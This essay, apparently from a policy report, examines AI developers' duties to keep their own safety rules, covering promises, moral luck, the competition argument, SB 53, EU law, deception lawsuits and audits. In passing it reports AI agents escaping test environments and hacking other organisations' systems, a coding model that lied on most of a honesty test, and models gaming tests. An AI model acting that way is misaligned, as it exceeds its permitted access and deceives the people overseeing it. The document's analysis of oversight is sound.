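Extra effort can create a new duty even if nobody relies on it. In Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), a building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by could save them only by letting it crush both of his arms. He may refuse because the sacrifice is so large, but it would be wrong to make the sacrifice and save only one child when he could save both by making it. Similarly, a developer might have no duty to pay for a third week of tests, but if it pays for them and the testers find a serious danger, it should not ignore the danger.

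This gives a developer a selfish reason not to look. GovAI describes a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, under which reaching a threshold could be so burdensome that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that avoided finding out, so a developer's duties have to include some testing, even if its own rules require none.

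### What a public promise adds

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on the assurance they give. Someone who makes a promise deliberately leads another person to expect that they will do something, knowing that the other person wants to be sure of it. The promiser must then do it, unless the other person releases them or there is a good enough reason not to.

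Publishing the 21-day rule could therefore make a moral difference between versions B and C. If the developer in B kept the rule in an internal handbook, it gave outsiders no assurance. If it advertised the rule to win customers, it did give outsiders an assurance, and it wronged them by stopping after 14 days. The developer in C wronged nobody in this way. However, the people whom the user hurt may never have heard of the rule. They can complain that 14 days was too short, but they could make the same complaint in version C.

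The public cannot easily release a company from a promise, because nobody has the authority to speak for everyone who relied on it. A company that wants to withdraw a public promise can still reduce the harm by giving plenty of notice.

GovAI thinks that many people understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, despite the exceptions in the text, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. On Scanlon's account this counts against Anthropic, because a promiser's duty comes from the expectations it knowingly creates as well as from its exact words. Anthropic could reply that anyone could read the exceptions. But if it knew that people were making important decisions without understanding the exceptions, it had reason to explain them.

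John Rawls gave a different explanation, in which promising is a useful social practice and people who benefit from it ought, in fairness, to follow its rules. On this view, a developer that breaks a public promise might do wrong even if nobody relied on it, and people may become less willing to believe other developers' promises. GovAI reports that some people already trust Anthropic less because of the change of policy, although GovAI itself largely accepts the company's reasons for it.

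Breaking a promise is sometimes justified. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help at a road accident has done nothing wrong, though they still owe the friend an explanation. Competition is usually a weaker reason for breaking a promise, because a developer knows about its competitors when it makes the promise. A promise to stop for safety's sake is valuable mainly because rivals might not stop.

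### Luck

In version A, the developer tested for all 21 days, but a user still did serious harm with the model. That developer would face angry victims and perhaps an inquiry. If another developer ran the same tests and released the same model, but the user fell ill and never carried out the plan, hardly anyone would hear of that developer.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this problem in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". People tend to think that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they judge others partly by results that depend on chance. This differs from hindsight bias, because a critic might estimate the odds correctly and still feel that the developer in version A deserves more blame than its twin.

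It helps to separate different senses of "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes someone who thinks they are stealing candy from a baby but is in fact stopping the baby from eating poison. Given the facts, the act is not wrong, but the person still deserves criticism. Derek Parfit's solution was to call the act wrong in a different sense. Another is to use "wrong" only for acts that are wrong given the facts, and to describe the thief's fault in other words.

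Version A is the reverse of the candy case. The developer should not have released the model, given everything that was true, including what nobody knew. But if 21 days was enough testing, releasing it was reasonable given the evidence. The twin's release was equally reasonable on the same evidence, so neither deserves blame.

But the developer in version A should act somewhat differently from its twin. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he quickly got over it. The developer in version A likewise has reason to help the victims and find out what its tests missed, even though it did nothing blameworthy.

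Nagel's driver is slightly careless because he has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he has only delayed a brake check. Version B can likewise be compared with a case in which the developer skipped the same tests for the same reasons but no one was harmed. It seems fairest to call the two developers equally careless, while accepting that only one of them has victims who can demand an apology and compensation. A regulator trying to prevent future harm should be almost as interested in the harmless case, though it may never find out about it.

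### Blaming a company and blaming its people

A company can make a decision that most of the people involved would not have made. Philip Pettit used this fact in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) to argue that groups can be responsible as groups. Suppose a committee of three will launch a model if a majority thinks its tests are adequate and a majority thinks its safeguards are.

| Member | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Would this member launch? |
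|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee launches the model, although two of its three members oppose the launch. If the launch causes harm, Ana and Ben can each say they were against it, and Chloe can say the committee followed its procedure. If only individuals can be blamed, there could be nobody to blame for a decision the company plainly made.

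Watson seems to have allowed for groups being responsible to others, since Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, quotes him applying the idea to "an individual (or group)". But Strawson's essay suggests a difficulty, because people tend to stop resenting someone who cannot feel guilt or obligation at all, and start treating that person as a problem to manage. A company has no feelings of its own. If that puts it beyond blame, outsiders should regulate it in the same way, without resentment.

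This seems hasty, because a company can do much of what guilt leads people to do. It can admit a fault, apologise, compensate the victims and change its rules, and it can give reasons for its decisions that outsiders can dispute. Strawson holds that nobody can really reason or quarrel with a person who is merely handled, but people often quarrel with AI companies.

Blaming the company does not excuse its people. Whoever designed the committee's procedure may be at fault, and so may an executive who pressed Ben to find the safeguards adequate. A safety lead who asked for the missing week and lost the argument is much less to blame, even if that person's name is on the release form.

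### The competition argument

Developers who continue despite serious risks can defend themselves with an argument in four steps:

1. Other developers will build equally powerful systems anyway.
2. Those systems will be less safe.
3. So if this developer stops, the world will be less safe.
4. So this developer is not to blame for continuing.

Anthropic relied on much of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

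Developers may be right that others will build a technology anyway, but wrong about how soon. A company's rivals could take over its customers and hire its researchers, but probably not immediately, and a delay would give people time to improve safeguards. A developer may reply that a delay is useful only if someone uses it well. However, its rivals' plans also depend on what it does. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to deal with the race. If every developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed, they help make the prediction true.

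The excuse of competition can also stop being true without people changing course. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up, but most of his colleagues stayed. A developer that relies on this excuse should therefore keep checking how close its competitors are, and decide in advance what it will do if they fall behind.

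Several AI companies justify continuing their work by saying that a rival's AI would be less safe. More than one of them can be right. If four developers rank from safest to least safe as W, X, Y and Z, then W, X and Y each have at least one less safe rival. But this helps X's case only if Y or Z would benefit from X stopping. If W would take over most of X's customers and staff, the world might be safer without X.

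A developer is a poor judge of this, because it knows its own precautions better than its rivals' and could lose a lot of money by stopping. GovAI warns that a company allowed to relax its rules whenever it adds little to the overall risk has an incentive to argue that it does. Developers can reasonably answer that somebody has to make a forecast, and that people who want them to stop are making one too. That is a good reason to keep the forecast but have someone with no stake in the answer check it.

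**Stopping makes the world less safe.** This step can be false even if the first two are true, because racing can make everyone more careless. Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to finish a powerful system first. When neither hurries, the risk of catastrophe is 4% if the careful company finishes first and 6% if the careless one does. If the careful company stops, the careless one has no reason to hurry, and the risk is 6%. If both race, hurrying adds *h* percentage points to each figure, and the overall risk is the average of 4 + *h* and 6 + *h*, which is 5 + *h*. Stopping is therefore safer if *h* is greater than 1.

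With these invented numbers, continuing is safer only if the hurry adds less than one percentage point of risk. If it adds three, the risk rises from 6% to 8%, even though the careless company is less safe and was always going to build the system. The careful company might reply that its research also makes its rival safer, which would offset some of the added risk. That is possible, but the company has to show both this and that it is the more careful of the two.

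The argument also works better for some precautions than others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered how much rich people ought to give to the poor when most others give very little. If each person should do whatever makes the outcome best, someone as rich as Parfit should give away almost everything. If each should give the amount that would be best if everyone gave it, that person should give much less. Other people's failures don't reduce what one owes on either view, but a developer that pleads competition claims that its competitors' failures reduce what it owes.

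The excuse of competition might hold for some dangers. A filter against questions about biological weapons may achieve little if a determined user can ask a rival's model instead, unlike a gift, which helps the person who receives it whatever other donors do. Competition might make it expensive to stop a model from giving its own users dangerous medical advice, but that safeguard protects those users even if no other company has one.

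**Continuing AI development is not blameworthy.** In 1973, Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but badly needs work. A laboratory offers him a job researching such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because George's own actions matter morally, as well as what happens in the world. If so, a developer might be right to stop even if stopping makes the world slightly less safe. But this does not show that George or the developer would deserve blame for going ahead.

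A developer could find some support in Parfit's idea of blameless wrongdoing. Parfit's character Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She thinks this is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. But she acts out of love, and it would be wrong to rid herself of that love, since things would go worse overall without it. Parfit thinks she can therefore say that her act is wrong but that she is not to blame. A developer might similarly say that the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier, and that such a company needs a competitive streak that sometimes leads it to launch too soon.

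The comparison is weak in one important respect. People cannot quickly change their deepest motives, so Clare could not stop loving her child just because strangers needed her help, but a company can change its launch date much more easily.

Parfit also describes a case that weakens the developer's excuse. A criminal will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The man ought to agree, although he knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. When he does help, merely to save his career, he acts wrongly. He was right to expose himself to that temptation, but that does not make the later acts right. Likewise, even if it was right to found a careful AI company and compete at the frontier, the company must still justify each early launch separately.

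In version B, the developer would have to defend skipping seven days of tests. Its peers tested for only 10 days, so it would probably have lost some sales and publicity by testing for another week. But that delay seems unlikely to have let someone more reckless determine the future of AI. The competition argument might excuse a company for staying in the industry without excusing it for skipping a test.

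The plea is weaker still from a company that helped to start the race, because it helped to create the pressure it now cites as an excuse. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and built another frontier company, which gave OpenAI one more rival. Developers can reply that the race would have begun without them, and that what matters now is the safest way forward. A developer that helped to start the race should indeed help to reduce the danger, but it has a stronger duty to do so than an outsider does, and should not expect much gratitude for it.

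If a developer cannot safely stop alone, it should at least try to make it possible for all developers to stop together. GovAI argued in early 2026 that, by its own logic, Anthropic should do more to campaign for binding rules. Karnofsky had said, in defending the new policy, that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI recognised that the politics were difficult, but still thought Anthropic was doing too little. It also suggested commitments that Anthropic could make alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

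### The calls to slow down

Later that year, developers and their employees began to ask for such rules. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

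In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. His charge is a reason to examine the plan closely, but a rule that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else.

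On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that the measure was easy to game. Until developers agree on a measure, each can still suspect the others of cheating.

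These appeals weaken the first step of the competition argument. It is harder for a developer to say that its rivals will carry on regardless when their leaders have publicly supported slowing down. The developer can still say that those leaders may not mean it, or that companies in other countries have agreed to nothing. Signing a letter is easy, and someone who supports a slowdown only if everybody joins can keep racing in the meantime.

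The pauses that companies made on their own are better evidence, because the companies gave something up to make them. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days in the autumn without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A pause that short doesn't show that a company could safely stop for a year, but the developer in version B needed only one more week.

If competition pushes careful companies to cut their tests, blaming them one at a time will probably not change much. Penalizing every company that cuts its tests would remove some of the advantage of doing so. A developer that uses competition as an excuse therefore has good reason to support such a penalty, and its excuse is much less believable if it lobbies against every rule that would also bind its rivals.

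## When the law makes a developer keep its own rules

Penalizing every company that cuts its tests requires a law. Legislators have mostly told developers to publish their own rules and follow them, rather than specifying how much testing is enough. Public authorities can also use older consumer-protection laws against a company whose conduct contradicts its statements. Neither kind of law requires proof that the developer was negligent, and often nobody needs to have been hurt.

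### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, precautions, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally.

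The company must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law would not cover a company's rules about dangerous medical advice to individual users.

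A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, misleads people about catastrophic risk or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Gallagher thinks this will deter very little. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, which Anthropic was reportedly approaching in 2026, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law does not specify whether a month of skipped tests is one violation or many, so the total penalty could exceed $1 million.

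The Attorney General also has to find out about the breach. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because little information is public. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on employees to report breaches. If staff who work on these risks have reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law and tell the Attorney General, the developer may not retaliate against them for it. The safety lead in version B of the invented case could therefore report the missing week of tests.

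Even when the facts are public, people can disagree about what a rule requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. If an attorney general sued over such a dispute, a judge would have to interpret the defendant's own wording. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against the party that drafted them but tend to interpret unclear penalties in the defendant's favour.

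The duty to report incidents has a large gap too. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to others in 2026, and that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer falls into a separate category, but counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

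New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed its own law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

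Congress could still override all three. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft by members of both parties, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years. By December nobody had formally introduced it. Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state law unless it first enacts a rigorous federal system, and that even then people should keep their right to sue under state law.

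### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this. A company that signs the Code commits to writing a safety framework and following it. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

Signatories have to assess their frameworks at least once a year. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that they must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. In California, a company has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification.

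The European Union's penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

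In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked both how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

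The Commission's own guidelines support the opposite reading. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for companies that want to comply, quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and that risk assessment must continue throughout that lifecycle. On that reading, a company's duties begin long before it releases the model. The exemption might still protect an experimental model that the company never intends to put on the market.

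The Act itself requires both companies to reduce serious risks, so if the Commission goes ahead, it will not have to show that either one broke a promise. It can ask whether a company's precautions were good enough even if the company followed its framework exactly.

### Lawsuits over what companies say

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the injury.

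Since the late 1990s the FTC has used these powers against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including many that had no legal duty to write one. It could treat a safety framework the same way. A first case usually ends with an order about future conduct, and large fines come later if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

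State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law. The eight who sued OpenAI over its safety claims in October 2026 filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits emphasise, to varying degrees, what OpenAI told parents. The suits also dispute OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

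The states' evidence includes OpenAI's rating of its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 and over, and its pledge, which they say it broke, to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They also cite OpenAI's original status as a nonprofit, which it has largely given up, as part of what they call a façade of safety. Iowa also makes a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

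Of these, the pledge on computing power is the closest to a rule that a company set for itself and broke. But breaking a promise is not normally deceptive in itself. The states would probably have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep the pledge, had no reasonable basis for making it, or let the public keep believing in it after abandoning it. The age ratings may be easier to attack, because they describe the product as it is now.

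The campaign groups that sued five companies in November rely on the leaders' warnings instead of their assurances, and argue that it is unfair to keep developing AI. Their suit uses California's unfair competition law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to oppose the practice. A court can order the company to stop, but cannot award damages.

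A leader's warning is good evidence that the company knew of a danger, but much weaker evidence that releasing a particular model was unfair, because the company may have tested that model properly even if its leader believes that AI in general might be disastrous. Warnings also make it harder to accuse a company of hiding the risk. AI companies now face some lawsuits for sounding too confident and others for sounding worried, so their lawyers may conclude that it is safest to say little.

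Campaigners might also try to use California's unfair competition law to enforce SB 53. The state's courts have let private plaintiffs base claims under that law on statutes that gave them no right to sue, unless the legislature clearly ruled this out. SB 53 reserves its civil penalty for the Attorney General but does not mention court orders requiring a developer to follow its own framework.

### The three broken, missing and changed rules

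Suppose the developer in the invented case is large enough for SB 53 to apply, has signed the EU Code, and is testing for catastrophic risks. It tested for 14 days in each version below.

| Version | SB 53 | EU law | Deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: broke its 21-day rule | A breach, if the rule was in its published framework | A breach of its framework | A possible case, if it told customers that it tested for 21 days |
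| C: had no rule | Probably no breach, if its framework covers the ten topics | No broken rule, but the Commission can ask whether 14 days was enough | No case without some other misleading claim |
| D: cut the rule to 14 days a week earlier | Probably no breach, if it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days | The Commission can ask whether 14 days was enough, and the AI Office must receive the change within five business days | A possible case, if it went on advertising 21 days |

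In version B, the Attorney General would not have to prove that the missing week mattered, or even that anyone was hurt. But the people the user harmed would get none of the penalty. They would have to bring their own suits and would normally need to show that the developer's conduct caused their injuries.

The developer in version C could satisfy SB 53 with a sentence such as "we test each model until our experts are satisfied". The law requires only that the developer describe its approach to testing. This sentence does that, and the developer could do almost any amount of testing without contradicting it.

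In version D, the developer changed its rule seven days before release, so under SB 53 it could publish the new rule and its reasons up to 23 days after the model came out. The EU's AI Office would normally learn of the change by about release day. California does not require the reasons to be good, but it forbids the developer to mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk. The change itself was legal, but if the developer wrote that the third week of tests had become redundant when it only wanted to launch on time, giving that false reason would break the law.

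### The incentive to write weak rules

Under SB 53 only the developer in version B faces a penalty, so a company's lawyers have reason to make a breach less likely. They could get the company to do more or to promise less, and promising less is usually cheaper.

An episode at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, fits this prediction. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, anyone could check the model's score against it. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

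This could be a response to the law, which by then had made it punishable for a developer to break its own rules. It could also be an attempt to comply with the law, since the new wording resembles the EU Code's. Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for the revision, which made 44 material changes. If xAI published none and the changes were also material under SB 53, it seems to have missed the 30-day deadline for justifying them.

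Microsoft made a smaller change but gave a clearer reason for it. In February 2026 it went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and described the change in its changelog as aligning with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU Code both require a review once a year, so Microsoft reduced its commitment to the legal minimum.

Judging by Zhu's wider figures, the law does not seem to be the main reason companies weaken their rules. The figures cover 306 material changes to existing commitments, not counting new ones, in 12 revisions by seven companies. In 75% of these changes, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78% in revisions before January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 72% in later ones. If fear of penalties were the main cause, the share should have risen.

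These numbers warrant caution. California had passed its law in September 2025, so companies had time to prepare, and a dozen revisions is a small sample. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. But the figures show that companies were weakening their rules before anyone could fine them for breaking one. Many of those rules were already vague. A later version of SaferAI's grading study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

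### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said this would be its framework for legal purposes, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law. Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner and sees it as an attempt to minimise commitments.

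| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, automated research | These, plus cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation |
| When a model reaches a threshold | Specific plans, and promises to delay in some situations | Tiers of risk with no binding precautions attached, according to Gallagher |
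| Checks on security | Until February 2026, plans for audits, which Anthropic expected to include testing by renowned experts | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
| Changes | A marked-up copy for most revisions | A changelog and a justification within 30 days |
| Penalty for a breach | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

The compliance framework covers more dangers than the voluntary policy does. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from the voluntary policy in version 3.0, as GovAI notes, but kept them in the compliance framework. The framework's requirements are weaker, however. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach of "regularly tested" unless the company had almost stopped testing. The old voluntary clause was more detailed but also not very strict, because it committed Anthropic only to "develop plans" for the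 audits.

Anthropic removed that clause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and Zhu treats the sentence about regular testing as what remains of it. In its long announcement of the new policy, Anthropic did not mention that its security audits now came under a different document, in vaguer words.

Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would ensure that developers' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its general promise to pause. This broke no law, because the promise was in its voluntary policy and not in the separate document it used to comply with SB 53. Even if Anthropic had used the voluntary policy to comply, it could still have deleted the promise, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

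The two documents are also linked. After Anthropic revised its voluntary threshold for automated research in July 2026, it changed the legal document to match, so a rule that Anthropic could rewrite freely determined one that California can enforce. Zhu could not compare the old and new legal texts because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website.

Anthropic might not be able to keep its voluntary policy entirely outside SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the voluntary policy quite well. An attorney general could argue that a company cannot avoid the law by giving one of its two frameworks a different name. The company would reply that the law requires only one. Even if the company won that argument, SB 53 would still prohibit it from misleading the public about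 whether it was following the voluntary policy, because the law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

A better reason for having two documents than avoiding penalties is that Anthropic would probably publish fewer ambitious statements about safety if each one could lead to a fine. OpenAI made the same choice with its own governance framework. Both companies still publish detailed voluntary policies, which is some evidence that keeping those policies out of the law helps. But as a result, authorities often cannot enforce the rules that outsiders care about most.

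### Setting minimum contents

A legislature can respond to the incentive problem by deciding what a framework must contain. SB 53 does this only in part. It lists ten topics, but a company could cover them all while promising very little about any of them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail as one of the choices California faces as it implements the law.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes a useful test for such rules: whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53's deadlines for reporting incidents pass this test, but its requirement that a company follow its own framework largely does not.

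The EU Code requires more. METR's example shows that a company must, among other things, always assess four kinds of risk, define at least one tier of danger that its models haven't yet reached, and set precautions for each tier. The company may go ahead only when it judges the risk acceptable. But the Code doesn't define the tiers. In METR's example, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR chose those numbers, and a company could choose laxer ones.

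Legislators have a good reason not to write such numbers themselves. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose view Gallagher reports, thinks the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to identify the best standards. American employment law already has a similar problem. Federal agencies wrote detailed guidelines for identifying discriminatory hiring tests in 1978, when tests were done with paper and pencil, and employers who use AI to screen applicants still work under them. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring regular updates. SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend changes to some of the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, and lawmakers could extend this requirement to the contents of frameworks.

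They could also set minimum requirements for how companies change their rules, and these would go out of date more slowly. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and were more likely to leave out weakened commitments than strengthened ones. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. In version D, the developer could still cut a week of tests, but it would have to tell people that it had.

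Minimum contents limit how weak a company's rules can be, but they do not give it a reason to go further. Suppose a law required 10 days of testing. The developers in versions B, C and D would all exceed the requirement by four days, but only the one in B would still face a penalty for how long it tested. Each company would do best to write "10 days" in its framework, however long it meant to test. To avoid this, a legislature could fine companies for testing less than the minimum and for misleading people about how much they test, but not for falling short of a stricter rule of their own.

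## What outside auditors check, and against which standard

A fine for misleading people about safety tests deters a developer only if somebody outside the company can find out what it tested. In accounting and food safety, third-party auditors often do this, using records the public can't see. Frontier developers have begun to give auditors access too. But a favourable audit can mean very different things, depending on what the auditors checked.

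### Three questions about the same tests

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own rules (compliance), whether its factual claims are true (accuracy), or whether its practices are good enough by a standard someone else set (adequacy). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes all three. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare what it does with its own policies, with regulations and with the industry's best practice.

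Suppose each developer in the invented case also made a public claim about its testing. The last two columns show the results under two possible outside standards, one requiring 10 days of testing and the other 21.

| Version | Compliance: did it follow its rule? | Accuracy: was its claim true? | Adequate if the standard is 10 days? | Adequate if it is 21 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | "We tested for 21 days": true | Yes | Yes |
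| B | No | "We test every model for 21 days": false | Yes | No |
| C | It had no rule | "We tested for 14 days": true | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | "The third week was redundant": depends on the test records | Yes | No |

The developer in version B broke its rule and misinformed the public, but would pass an adequacy audit under the 10-day standard. In version D, an auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, but one checking accuracy would read the results from earlier models and might learn that testers had often found problems in the third week that they missed in the first two.

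An auditor who checked only whether a developer followed its own rules would have nothing to report about version C, in which the company wrote none, and little to report about a developer whose rule was to test until its experts were satisfied. An audit of whether the testing was adequate treats B, C and D alike, because all three tested for 14 days. A company therefore gains nothing in an adequacy audit by writing no rules.

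Choosing the standard is the difficult part. Counting days of testing is crude, since a developer could test for 21 days and never test for the danger that later hurt someone. This may have happened in version A, which passes every column.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the developer in version B hires an auditor after the release, and they agree that the audit will cover only the model. The auditor could test the model thoroughly without learning that a week of testing never took place. Drawing a conclusion about the whole company from that one part would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They want audits to cover a company's hardware and decision-making as well as its models, including models that only its own staff use.

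Events in 2026 support a broad scope for audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. An audit limited to products on sale would not have examined those environments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The newspaper relied on company emails, which auditors would not find by testing models.

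The auditor then needs access, which in version B would include test logs, records of the computing power the tests used, and interviews with the testers. Developers have good reasons to guard some information, since a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone get round it. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though somebody would have to check the summaries.

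Genuine evidence can still mislead auditors. Logs can show that tests ran without showing that anyone read the results. A model may do well on a test because its developer knew the questions and trained it to answer them. Auditors should therefore be able to choose their own measures of safety and keep companies from gaming them.

The auditor then gives an opinion. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, but not to influence its conclusions. Financial auditors use standard categories: a clean opinion, a qualified opinion that names an exception, an adverse opinion, or a disclaimer if they could not get enough evidence to judge. The developer in version B should get a qualified or adverse opinion on compliance, or a disclaimer if it refused to hand over its logs.

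Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer may dispute an unwelcome finding or press the auditor to narrow the scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The warning is still plausible, because a company that learns of a serious flaw shortly before a launch has a strong motive to dispute it.

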